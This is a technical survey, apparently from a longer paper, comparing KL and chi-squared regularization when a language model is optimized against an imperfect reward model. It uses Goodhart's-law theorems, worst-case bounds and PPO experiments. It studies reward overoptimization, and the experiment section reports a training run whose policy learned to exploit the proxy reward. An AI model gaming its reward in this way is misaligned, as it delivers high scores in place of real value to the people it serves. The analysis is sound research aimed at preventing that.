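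*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) uses a baseball example to show the effect of assuming the wrong tail. Roberto Clemente hit 0.400 in his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, the best of 18 players whose overall average was 0.265. A model with Gaussian abilities predicted that he would hit 0.290 for the rest of the season, keeping less than a fifth of his lead over that average. He hit 0.346, keeping three fifths of it. The Gaussian model pulled every player's score toward the average by the same fraction. Replacing the Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution, a power law of index 1, reduced prediction error by up to 7 percent. The longer-tailed models pulled the best scores in less and scores near the average in slightly more. Linear reweighting has the opposite bias, since it favours moderately high scores over the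 highest ones.

### How much error each policy picks up

Tweedie's formula also gives the average error under any policy that reweights by score. Multiply both sides by w, average under the reference model, and integrate by parts to move the derivative from f_U to w. The result is

True gain = proxy gain − σ_X² × E₀[w′(U)]

where w′ is the slope of the density ratio as a function of the score. Under exponential tilting the slope is w/β, which averages 1/β, so the average error is σ_X²/β whatever the distribution of V. Under linear reweighting the slope is constant above the threshold t and zero below it. The average error is then σ_X² divided by the *mean excess*, the average amount by which responses that score above t exceed it.

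The mean excess of a Gaussian score shrinks as t rises, so the average error under linear reweighting keeps growing. For an exponential tail, the mean excess stays at 1/λ and the average error levels off at σ_X²λ. For a Pareto tail, the mean excess grows in proportion to t and the average error goes to zero, so stronger optimization raises the true value of the policy's output while reducing its error.

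### Exponential true value

Let V follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, shifted to have mean zero. Its standard deviation is 1. Suppose first that the error is negligible.

Multiplying the density by exp(V/β) lowers the rate from 1 to 1 − 1/β, so the tilted policy exists only for β above 1. The gain g is 1/(β − 1), and the KL divergence works out to

KL = g − ln(1 + g)

For linear reweighting, suppose the threshold is above the lowest possible value. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the excess over t is again exponential with rate 1. Weighting by the excess gives it the density x × exp(−x), with a mean of 2. Raising the threshold by 1 adds 1 to the gain and 1 nat to the KL divergence, and the full calculation gives

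Gain from linear reweighting = KL + 0.577

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The formula holds from 0.42 nats upward. Below that, the policy keeps every response.

| KL divergence, in nats | Gain, tilting | Gain, linear reweighting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.58 | 27% |
| 5 | 7.09 | 5.58 | 21% |
| 10 | 12.61 | 10.58 | 16% |

The loss peaks at just over 27 percent near 1.4 nats, about two and a half times the Gaussian maximum. It then shrinks because both gains grow by roughly one standard deviation per nat. Tilting's absolute advantage still widens, from 0.57 at 1 nat to 2.03 at 10. With Gaussian scores, gains grow only with the square root of the number of nats, so strong optimization yields larger gains under both penalties when the tail is longer.

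Best-of-n sampling does about as well here as linear reweighting. The expected gain from taking the best of n exponential draws is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. At n = 400, the gain is 5.57 for a KL divergence of 4.99 nats, which matches linear reweighting to two decimal places. A developer content with best-of-400 has therefore accepted a gain 21 percent smaller than tilting would give at the same KL divergence.

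At equal chi-squared divergence, the ranking reverses, as it did for Gaussian scores, but far more sharply. The tilted policy's coverage coefficient is 1/(1 − g²), which becomes infinite when the gain g reaches one standard deviation, at β = 2 and a KL divergence of only 0.31 nats. Tilting therefore gains less than one standard deviation at any finite chi-squared divergence. Linear reweighting gains 1 + ln(C/2) for any coverage coefficient C of at least 2, so its gain grows without limit as C increases. It reaches 1.58 at C = 3.6.

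Adding back an error with the same variance as true value gives h = 0.5. As before, the error leaves the true gain from tilting at a given β unchanged, but it increases the KL divergence by σ_X²/(2β²). Since β is above 1, this adds at most half a nat. At 5 nats, the true gain from tilting is 6.66, only 6 percent below the 7.09 available from a perfect score. In the Gaussian case, errors of the same relative size reduced the true gain by 29 percent at any budget.

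With this error, linear reweighting gains 5.08 in true value at 5 nats, so its loss relative to tilting rises from 21 to 24 percent. Its loss in proxy score is only 19 percent. The two percentages were equal under Gaussian value, but here a developer who compared the penalties by proxy score would underestimate the loss in true value from the chi-squared penalty.

### Pareto true value

When true value has a Pareto tail, the difference between the penalties can no longer be stated as a percentage. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues applies to heavy-tailed true value as well as to heavy-tailed error, so the construction that makes a KL penalty useless against heavy-tailed errors also lets a policy reach any gain in true value with almost no KL divergence.

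Suppose true values, before centring, start at 1 and exceed v with probability v⁻³, the power law used earlier to illustrate Theorem 1. They average 1.5 and have a standard deviation σ_V of 0.87. The policy with a cutoff of a million again gains at least 10 for 0.0003 nats, but now the gain is in true value, because the rare responses it promotes score highly for being good rather than through error.

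No such bargain exists under a chi-squared limit. The covariance bound that limits the average error applies equally to true value, so any policy within a chi-squared budget c satisfies

True gain ≤ σ_V√c

The bound holds for every value distribution with finite variance and every policy, including those with direct access to V. A gain of 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 133. Linear reweighting needs 224 because it reaches the bound only while it keeps every response, here up to c = 3. Beyond that point, its gain grows only as the cube root of the coverage coefficient. At a gain of 10, linear reweighting has a KL divergence of 4.7 nats, more than 10,000 times the cutoff policy's.

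The bound is vacuous when V has infinite variance, as it does for a Pareto tail with an index of 2 or less. The average score can then rise without limit at a finite chi-squared divergence too, and the chi-squared objective has no maximum either.

Exact tilting is undefined for any Pareto index, because exp(U/β) eventually grows faster than any power law shrinks, which makes Z infinite. The tilted policy does exist on a finite set of responses. For example, suppose there are a million equally likely responses, whose scores have no error and are spaced to match the same power law. The best has a value of 100, the next two have 79 and 69, and the average is 1.5. At β = 10, tilting puts 1.8 percent of the probability on the best response and leaves most of the rest close to the reference model. The KL divergence is 0.20 nats, and the average value rises by 2.3, with four fifths of that gain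 coming from the best response. Linear reweighting raises the average by about 0.7 at the same KL divergence, roughly two thirds less than tilting does.

Lowering β from 6 to 5 raises the best response's share of the tilted policy's output from 90 to 98 percent. Under linear reweighting, the best response also dominates eventually, but raising its share from 2 to 90 percent requires a nearly 200-fold reduction in β. Concentrating on the top-scoring response is right if its score is correct, but the worst choice if its score is a large error. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which case applies, so evidence about real reward models matters.

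### What theorems on Goodhart's law add

The Pareto example had no error, but a long-tailed true value can keep its advantage even when errors are heavy-tailed, provided its own tail is heavier. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure (U here) equal to a goal (V) plus an independent discrepancy (X). Suppose goal and discrepancy both have power-law tails with finite variance, and the goal's tail is heavier. If only the options with the highest measure are kept, the correlation between measure and goal among them goes to 1 as selection gets stricter. This is because the goal varies over a range that grows with the cutoff, and the discrepancy becomes small relative to that range.

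If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, but the harm may appear only under strong selection. In one calculation, the discrepancy had a much heavier tail than the goal but a standard deviation 256 times smaller, and the goal began to decline only when selection kept about one option in four million.

Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues covers Gaussian errors directly. Suppose the error is independent of the true value V, and the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, with no sudden jumps. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average V of responses scoring above a cutoff goes to infinity as the cutoff does. V's tail can be as heavy as a finite mean allows.

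Correlation alone is a poor test of whether optimization helps. With Gaussian value and Gaussian error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation among the selected options slowly falls to zero while the average true value keeps rising in proportion to the cutoff. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers correlation and average true value separately and distinguishes four outcomes.

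| Outcome | Proxy score among the selected responses | Average true value as the cutoff rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays informative | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Correlation with value goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Goes to its minimum |

For independent goals and errors, they classify a heavy-tailed goal with a light-tailed error as "no Goodhart", and a light-tailed goal with a light-tailed error as benign. The second label is too broad, because an exponential goal is light-tailed, yet with Gaussian error its correlation with the score doesn't fade as the cutoff rises. Above a high cutoff, the score has standard deviation 1/λ, and the error varies around its expected value with standard deviation σ_X. The correlation therefore settles at 1/√(1 + λ²σ_X²), which equals √h,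 its value before any selection. An exponential goal is the boundary case. The correlation falls to 0 for goals with thinner tails, such as a Gaussian, and rises to 1 for goals with Pareto tails.

### How dependence can undo the advantage

All these favourable results assume that error is independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption in two settings, but report no result without independence when true value is heavy-tailed.

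In the first setting, true value V and error X are jointly Gaussian. When the score U is above a high cutoff m, the average true value is about m × Cov(V, U)/Var(U), which rises with m whenever V has a larger variance than X. Otherwise, it can fall. For example, if V has variance 1, X has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, then Cov(V, U) is −0.5 and Var(U) is 2, so each extra point of score lowers expected true value by a quarter of a point.

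In the second setting, the goal is exponentially distributed, the discrepancy follows a power law, and large discrepancies occur mainly when the goal is small. Selecting for the measure then drives the goal to its minimum of zero, which is the strong outcome. The goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, because a discrepancy of a given size then implies an even smaller goal. A developer therefore can't judge from tail weight alone how bad the outcome will be.

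El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a harsher example, in which the discrepancy has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal. Only its tail changes, becoming heaviest where the goal is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal among the selected options goes to minus infinity. A developer who checked the reward model's bias and variance at each level of the goal would not detect the problem.

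The score also has to reflect the long upper tail in true value. Suppose a reward model scores every response worth more than 10 as if it were average. The highest scores then belong to responses worth at most 10, however heavy the tail of V, and stronger optimization can't recover the more valuable ones. Designers sometimes limit the score's range deliberately. Kwa and colleagues consider a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit, which is heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward to a bounded range protects against extreme scores but removes the incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. Linear reweighting is milder than clipping in this respect, because a higher-scoring response still gets more weight.

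The lower tail of true value can also cause error. If a few responses are disastrous but the reward model gives them ordinary scores, each has a huge positive error. In a discussion they call speculative, El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when true value has a long tail but the score does not, the upper tail of the error is essentially the mirror image of the lower tail of true value. Kwa and colleagues accept that a light-tailed score can be the sum of a heavy-tailed value and a heavy-tailed error that offset each other, but they consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice.

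## Worst-case guarantees for chi-squared and what they cost under light tails

The exact calculations so far depended on how value and error are distributed, which a developer rarely knows. Worst-case guarantees require almost no assumptions about the error, and they are the main theoretical argument for chi-squared regularization. But because they must hold even for the worst possible error, the performance they guarantee may be far below what the policy achieves when errors are light-tailed.

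### A bound that needs only a finite variance

The covariance bound from the Gaussian comparison holds for any policy and any error with finite variance:

Average error ≤ σ_X × √(chi-squared divergence)

The bound is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Equality holds only when w − 1 is proportional to X, so a policy would have to weight responses by their errors and ignore their value. A policy that uses only the score can't do this. If value and error are independent and linear reweighting keeps every response, the average error is √(1 − h) times the bound.

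The corresponding KL bound needs more. For every β above zero,

Average error ≤ β × KL + β log E₀[exp(X/β)]

If X has a heavy upper tail, the last term is infinite for every β, and the bound is useless. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the failure with a rule that picks one of n heavy-tailed draws, taking the largest with probability c/log n and a random one otherwise. As a sampling policy, this means occasionally running best-of-n, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most c for every n. Suppose errors exceed u with probability exp(−√u), and let c = 0.1. The policy then raises the average error by 1.5 when n is a million and by 2.9 when n is a trillion. The increase grows without limit as n grows, although the KL divergence never exceeds 0.1 nats. The chi-squared divergence, by contrast, rises from 26 to more than six million between the same two values of n.

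### Certifying a rise in true value

A bound on the error becomes a guarantee about true value once the developer measures how far the score has risen. In Theorem 5.1, Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that score and true value have a positive correlation r under the reference model. For any policy that uses only responses the reference model can produce,

True gain / σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_U − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

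where σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of true value and score.

To prove the theorem, we express both quantities in units of their standard deviations and subtract r times the true value from the score. The remainder has variance 1 − r², so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average under the new policy is at most the square-root term in the formula. Rearranging gives the theorem. When the error is uncorrelated with true value, the remainder is X/σ_U, and the theorem is the error bound in different units.

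We can test the theorem's guarantee on Gaussian data with r = 0.6, which corresponds to h = 0.36. If optimization is weak enough that linear reweighting keeps almost every response, the proxy gain in standard deviations equals the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The theorem guarantees a true gain of (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or 0.33, times that square root, while the actual gain is 0.6 times it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Lemma A.2 that no policy can have a larger guaranteed gain at the same divergence. The guaranteed share of the actual gain is 1/(1 + √(1 − r²)), which is 56 percent here and never below half.

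The gap widens with stronger optimization. In the table below, true gains are measured in standard deviations of true value and are the same for both policies. The last column uses the KL bound instead of the chi-squared bound, a substitution that is valid only because the errors are Gaussian.

| Rise in score, in standard deviations | True gain | Certified by chi-squared, linear reweighting | Certified by chi-squared, tilting | Certified by KL, tilting |
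|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.14 | none | 0.42 |
| 1.9 | 1.14 | none | none | 0.63 |

The chi-squared certificate stops guaranteeing a gain in true value once the score has risen by about 0.91 standard deviations under tilting, or about 1.42 under linear reweighting. True value keeps rising past these points in both cases. A developer who knows that the errors are Gaussian can use the KL certificate instead, which guarantees 56 percent of the true gain from tilting however far the score rises.

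The theorem also gives a way to choose how strongly to optimize. Laidlaw and colleagues turn its right-hand side into a training objective, the proxy gain minus σ_U√(1 − r²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. On the Gaussian data, the policy that maximizes this objective raises the score by 0.90 standard deviations and true value by 0.54. Linear reweighting with a threshold at three standard deviations would raise true value by 2.1, so a developer who used the theorem's coefficient unchanged would get about a quarter of that gain. This loss comes entirely from stopping early and is much larger than the 11 percent lost to the shape of the weights. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues searched over a range of smaller coefficients.

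Linear reweighting has a better guarantee than the theorem provides when it keeps every response to a prompt. In that case, w is exactly 1 plus a multiple of the centred score. The true gain is the covariance of V with w, so it equals r × σ_V × √(chi-squared divergence) for any joint distribution with finite variances. The 0.6 in the example therefore doesn't depend on Gaussian data. A positive correlation ensures an improvement, even if a few responses have enormous errors. Tilting doesn't have this property, as a small example shows.

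| Response | Reference probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | −5 | 5 |

Here r is 0.95. With its threshold at A's score, linear reweighting raises the average score by 1.02 and true value by 0.97. Tilting to the same average score raises true value by only 0.35, because C receives 7 percent of the probability. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.34 for the tilted policy, so the bound is nearly exact here, though it was very loose on Gaussian data. At β = 0.8, tilting leaves true value about 0.4 below the reference model's. Linear reweighting also fails if the developer keeps optimizing, and C has all the probability by the time the threshold reaches B's score.

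The theorem may also fail to certify an improvement that is easy to achieve. Lemma A.3 gives examples in which some policy improves both score and true value, yet the theorem's lower bound is never positive. One example has two prompts and a correlation of at most 0.5. With r = 0.5, three quarters of the variance in scores lies between the prompts. This variation inflates σ_U, but the policy can't optimize it because it can't choose its prompts. Applying the theorem to each prompt separately would solve the problem in this example, since score and value agree perfectly on the only prompt that offers a choice.

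For systems that act over many steps, the theorem requires penalizing the divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing differences in the actions chosen at each step can't give a comparable guarantee in general, because small differences can lead to very different situations later. The two divergences are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt.

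### Competing with every well-covered policy

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained policy with the reference model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* sets a more ambitious standard by comparing the trained policy with every other policy at once. Its algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO corresponds to a KL penalty, and χPO adds a chi-squared penalty by changing one function in the training loss.

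Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to constant factors,

Shortfall ≤ √(C × ε²) + β × C + ε² / β

The shortfall is the true value of any chosen comparison policy minus that of the trained policy, and C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. The learned reward's mean squared error under the reference model, ε², decreases in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of preference pairs.

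We use a plain chi-squared penalty and take the error's standard deviation σ_X as given, which keeps the argument short. Let c be the chi-squared divergence of the comparison policy and d that of the trained policy.

The comparison policy's true value exceeds its proxy score by at most σ_X√c. This first term allows for the possibility that the reward model underrates a good policy. The trained policy maximizes the penalized score, so its proxy score is at least the comparison policy's proxy score minus βc plus βd. The βc term is the *bias*, which arises because the penalty discourages moving toward the better policy even when the reward model is right.

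Finally, the trained policy's true value may be lower than its proxy score by up to σ_X√d, but the penalty also subtracts βd from the objective. The difference σ_X√d − βd is at most σ_X²/(4β), whatever d is. This is the *overoptimization* term. Under a KL penalty, the corresponding difference is σ_X√d minus β times the KL divergence. This difference can be very large because d can be large while the KL divergence is small.

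Adding the three terms and choosing the best β gives a shortfall of at most 2σ_X√c. This guarantee is very weak on Gaussian data. The comparison policy's gain is at most σ_V√c, so the guarantee implies an improvement over the reference model only if σ_V is more than twice σ_X, which requires a signal share above 0.8. With h = 0.36 and a small c, the bound on the shortfall is 1.6√c standard deviations of the score. The actual shortfall relative to the best policy with the same c is 0.15√c, less than a tenth as much.

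The best β also depends on C, which varies with the comparison policy. Without knowing C, Huang and colleagues set β in proportion to 1/√n, and the shortfall then grows with C instead of √C. For a comparison policy with C = 100, this makes the shortfall larger by a further factor of ten. They show that a single best β exists for a given problem but say it is unclear how to find it from data.

### An example that defeats the KL penalty

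Bounds for DPO grow with the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model could represent, even if the comparison policy's coefficient is small. A weaker bound doesn't by itself show that DPO performs worse, so Huang and colleagues also construct an example in which it does.

The reference model gives a safe response half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs, and a common alternative has the remaining probability. The safe response has a true reward of 0.5, one rare response has a true reward of 1, and the other two responses have a true reward of 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, which leaves no way to tell which one is good. Suppose the learned reward favours the wrong one. No method could be expected to find the good rare response, but a sensible method should still do about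 as well as always giving the safe response, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

With β proportional to 1/√n, χPO falls short of the safe response by an amount of order 1/√n. Tilting with β at or below 1/(2 log n) gives the overrated response at least as much probability as the safe one. But at β = 1/log n, tilting puts all but about 2/√n of the probability on the safe response and does about as well as χPO, so this example rules out only small KL coefficients. Huang and colleagues state that a more elaborate construction extends the failure to all KL coefficients.

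Every KL coefficient β does poorly on a single problem if the common alternative is nearly as good as the safe response. Let the alternative's value be 0.45 and let n be a million. The reference model then averages 0.475, and always giving the safe response would yield 0.5. A KL penalty needs a small β to distinguish 0.5 from 0.45, but a small β also amplifies the overrated response exponentially. The best β, near 0.06, gives an average of 0.4835, which is a third of the possible improvement. Linear reweighting with its threshold at 0.45 gives the common alternative zero probability and the overrated response a probability of about 1 in 90,000, so its average is within 0.00001 of 0.5.

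The KL penalty fails here because the useful differences between responses are small and the error on one very rare response is large. This combination doesn't arise when value and error are independent and Gaussian, because large errors are no more common than their variance implies and a very high score is still evidence of a good response.

### What no method can avoid

The same term √(C × ε²) limits methods that leave the model unchanged and choose among its responses at run time. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues consider any algorithm that can draw responses from the reference model, see their probabilities and score them with a flawed reward model. The reward model's mean squared error under the reference model is ε². They prove that for any such algorithm, and any achievable coverage coefficient C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the algorithm falls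 short of some policy with coverage at most C by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

A simple case shows why some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a fraction 1/C of responses belong to a special group, and the reward model scores every response as 0. Responses outside the group are worth 0. Those inside are either all worth δ or all worth −δ, and the algorithm has no information about which. The mean squared error is δ²/C, and setting this equal to ε² gives δ = √(C × ε²). An algorithm that usually picks from the group has a large shortfall if the group is bad, and one that usually avoids it has a large shortfall if the group is good. In one of the two cases the shortfall is at least δ/2. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.25.

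The adversary in this example puts all the error, with the same sign, in the one region that matters. Errors that were independent across responses would largely average out there, so the Gaussian case is much easier. With h = 0.5 and the threshold of three standard deviations from the Gaussian comparison, C is about 1,400, and linear reweighting by the flawed score falls short of the best policy with the same coverage by 0.73 standard deviations of the score. The worst-case formula gives 6.6, more than the best policy's total gain. The Gaussian shortfall grows no faster than the square root of log C, whereas the formula grows with the square root of C. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of reward quality and that their bounds may be conservative.

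The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. It draws N responses, uses their scores to estimate the threshold for linear reweighting, and then accepts a response with probability proportional to its weight. Its guarantee has the same three terms as the one for χPO, and with the right β the total is of order √(C × ε²). If scores range from 0 to R, the algorithm needs roughly R/β samples, because no response can have a weight much larger than that. Drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee, since β alone controls how strongly the algorithm optimizes.

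Best-of-N sampling has no control other than N. Increasing N makes the sample more likely to include a good response, so the shortfall from missing one shrinks roughly as C/N. But best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by as much as N, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the shortfall from reward error can grow as ε√N. With the best choice of N, the total shortfall is of order (C × ε²)^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues show that this dependence on ε is unavoidable for best-of-N, even on problems with a modest C. If ε is 0.001, the optimal algorithm's shortfall is of order 0.001 and best-of-N's is of order 0.01.

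That tenfold difference also requires a carefully chosen problem, in which the comparison policy has a small average density ratio but a very large maximum one. When responses are either right or wrong, the best policy gives equal weight to every right answer, so the average and the maximum are the same and best-of-N comes close to the optimal rate. The separation does not appear on Gaussian data, where best-of-six closely matched linear reweighting.

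### Bounds that use the tail

A developer may know roughly how fast the tail of the error falls, which is a stronger assumption than finite variance but weaker than a Gaussian error. Zhang and colleagues derive bounds for this case using the *Rényi divergence* of order α, defined as log E₀[w^α] / (α − 1). It equals the logarithm of the coverage coefficient at α = 2 and approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1.

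Their Theorem 5.2 uses the tail exponent θ and scale K defined earlier. For any policy with Rényi divergence D,

Proxy gain ≤ K × (2^(1/θ) × (D + a)^(1/θ) + 2)

where a is a constant that depends on α and θ. The bound grows like √D for Gaussian-like tails, in proportion to D for exponential tails, and like D² for a heavy tail with θ = ½. A limit on the Rényi divergence therefore rules out the unlimited score inflation that a KL limit permits.

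The theorem limits how far the score can rise but does not guarantee that true value rises with it. A policy could satisfy the bound even if all of its gain were error. If the error has a known tail, the same inequality limits how far the error can rise, and subtracting that limit from the measured proxy gain would give a lower bound on the true gain.

The large constants limit how useful that would be. For α = 2 and errors that exceed u with probability exp(−√u), which gives θ = ½, the simple Cauchy–Schwarz bound is tighter until the coverage coefficient exceeds half a million, even with the smallest constant a that their comparison lemma permits. For light tails, the additive 2K keeps the bound from shrinking to zero as the policy approaches the reference model, so it can't be used to certify a small improvement. Mroueh's KL bound for sub-Gaussian scores does shrink to zero.

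Other values of α give intermediate penalties. The optimal weight is proportional to (U − t) raised to the power 1/(α − 1) above a threshold t, so α = 1.5 gives squared weights and α = 3 gives square-root weights. Smaller values of α favour the highest scores more strongly but require a lighter tail. Chi-squared requires the score to have finite variance, while α = 1.5 requires a finite third moment.

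### Fresh data and better feedback

The examples where KL fails rely on errors that persist throughout training. In online training, people judge responses from the current policy, so they soon correct the rating of an overrated response that becomes common. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* analyses this setting for many divergences. Over T rounds, the total shortfall of its first algorithm grows only in proportion to log T, both for KL and for χPO's combined KL and chi-squared penalty.

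The bound also contains a constant that depends on the divergence. For KL, the constant is exactly 1. For the combined penalty, it is the largest value of 1/(1 + 2w) over all responses, which is close to 1 if the policy makes at least one response very unlikely. The two guarantees are therefore almost the same. For a pure chi-squared penalty, it is the largest value of 1/(2w), which is infinite when the policy gives a response zero probability. The theory excludes this case.

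These results show that KL's large theoretical disadvantage in offline training, where the data are fixed in advance, doesn't carry over to this form of online training. They don't establish that the two penalties produce equally valuable policies, because the analysis measures each policy's shortfall against the best value of its own penalized objective. That shortfall leaves out any reward lost because of the penalty itself.

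More informative feedback can also reduce the absolute difference. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, study data that record which response is preferred and by how much. They start from a bound for DPO that grows with the square root of the largest coverage coefficient in the policy class and contains a factor exp(2R), where R is the maximum reward. This factor, which is about 22,000 for R = 5, arises because comparisons between a very good and a very bad response almost always have the same outcome, so they give little information about the size of the difference.

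Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove the exponential dependence, and that their methods tolerate some inaccuracy in the ratings. The same exponential factor appears in the χPO guarantee, so better feedback could help under either penalty. Both guarantees multiply the reward error by a coverage term, so a smaller error leaves less loss for chi-squared regularization to prevent. Viano and colleagues also note that one of their methods could use a chi-squared penalty in place of KL, which would combine the two remedies.

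### Dependence on a capable reference model

All of these guarantees favour responses that the reference model already produces fairly often, so one could object that a chi-squared limit helps only when the reference model is already capable. If the reference model produces good responses extremely rarely, a policy within the limit can't give them much probability.

A simple calculation supports the objection. If the reference model succeeds at a task one time in a thousand, raising its success rate to one half requires a KL divergence of 2.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 249. If it succeeds one time in a million, reaching one half requires 6.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 250,000. A chi-squared limit just large enough for the first improvement would have to be about 1,000 times larger to allow the second, whereas a KL limit would have to be only about twice as large.

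For a single task scored as success or failure, the choice of penalty makes no difference once the developer has tuned β, because either penalty can produce any success rate above the reference rate. The choice matters when the same coefficient applies to many tasks. In the table below, each penalty uses the coefficient that raises a 20 percent success rate to 90 percent.

| Success rate of the reference model | With the chi-squared penalty | With the KL penalty |
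|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 97% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

On easy tasks, the chi-squared penalty does slightly better than the KL penalty. On hard ones, it multiplies a low success rate by at most about 5.4, while the KL penalty multiplies the odds of success by 36. If the score comes from a perfect checker, there are no reward errors to guard against, so the chi-squared guarantee provides no benefit to offset the smaller gain on hard tasks.

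The comparison changes when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the reference model never succeeds on some task, but the checker wrongly accepts one response in a thousand. The last row then gives the share of false successes, 0.5 percent under chi-squared and 3.5 percent under KL. The score is the same in both situations, so any penalty based on it that promotes rare successes promotes rare mistakes equally. The lower bound for run-time methods shows more generally that when errors may be concentrated on rare responses, poor coverage limits every algorithm, not only those that use chi-squared.

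The strength of the guarantee depends on how good the reference model is. Laidlaw and colleagues show in Corollary A.1 that if the reference model is nearly optimal, any policy with a positive certificate is nearly optimal too. If the reference model is weak, a positive certificate guarantees only that the policy is better than that model. The objection is therefore right about how much these guarantees can deliver, but a developer with a weak model and an unreliable reward still has a reason to avoid making the model worse.

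A developer can also make the trained model the new reference model after each round. The success rate then rises from 0.1 percent to 71 percent in four rounds with the chi-squared coefficient in the table, and to 56 percent in two rounds with the KL coefficient. Each round's guarantee depends on the reward model's error under the latest reference model, so the developer has to keep collecting judgments of that model's responses.

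## Training and sampling experiments that compare the two penalties

The Gaussian calculation predicts that chi-squared regularization loses up to 11 percent of the true gain at equal KL divergence. Testing this would require light-tailed errors, two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model, and enough precision to distinguish a gain of 1.0 from a gain of 0.9. Most published experiments use reward models that fail badly under strong optimization, so they provide more evidence about the protection chi-squared regularization offers than about the gain it loses.

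### A chatbot trained with each penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy score. An 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3 supplied the gold reward, which stood in for true value. They tried nine coefficients for each penalty, with five random seeds each. The table gives the median gold reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16.

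| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | **16.94** | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | **16.81** |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

At its best coefficient, chi-squared reached 16.94 ± 0.07 and KL reached 16.81 ± 0.27 (standard deviations across seeds). These are gains of 0.57 and 0.44 over the reference model, so chi-squared gained about 30 percent more. But the difference of 0.13 is slightly less than its standard error, about 0.15 with five seeds. A loss of 10 percent of the KL gain would be only 0.044. Laidlaw and colleagues would have needed more than 200 seeds for each penalty to make a difference that small equal to two standard errors.

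The experiment gives better evidence about tuning. Chi-squared beat the reference model at five of the nine coefficients, which span a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two neighbouring ones. Laidlaw and colleagues used the gold reward to pick the best coefficient, but a developer can't observe true value. A developer who has to guess the coefficient is therefore more likely to improve on the reference model with chi-squared.

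The table also shows that comparing the penalties at equal coefficients can mislead. KL is ahead at the four largest coefficients and behind at the other five, so a researcher who tested a single value could have reported either result. Neighbouring coefficients differ by a factor of about three, and for both penalties the next coefficient below the best one produced a policy much worse than the reference model, so the true peak of either curve could lie between two tested values.

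As a second check, Laidlaw and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's responses with the reference model's. The median win rate was 52.8 percent for chi-squared and 51.5 percent for KL. The five chi-squared seeds ranged from 52.0 to 54.0 percent, while the KL seeds ranged from 11.9 to 53.8 percent because one of them had learned to exploit the proxy. The best runs under the two penalties were almost equally good, and the penalties differed most clearly in the risk of a bad run.

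That failed run also casts some doubt on the gold reward. With a standard deviation of 0.27 across five seeds, no seed can have scored more than about 0.7 below the median, so the failed run's gold reward was at least 16.1. The 8-billion-parameter model rated the run's responses nearly as good as the reference model's, while GPT-4o-mini preferred the reference model's responses 88 percent of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy directly on the larger reward model because they had found that strong enough optimization could exploit it too.

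### The gradient of a penalty

Both penalties in this experiment may also have differed from the divergences they were named after. Laidlaw and colleagues added a term to the PPO loss for each sampled response:

Chi-squared: λ × (w + 1/w − 2)

KL: λ × (log w + 1/w − 1)

Here λ is the penalty coefficient. The average of 1/w under the new policy is 1, so on average these terms equal λ times the two divergences. But training follows the gradient, and changing the policy changes both w for each response and how often the policy samples that response. A term added to the loss usually accounts only for the change in w.

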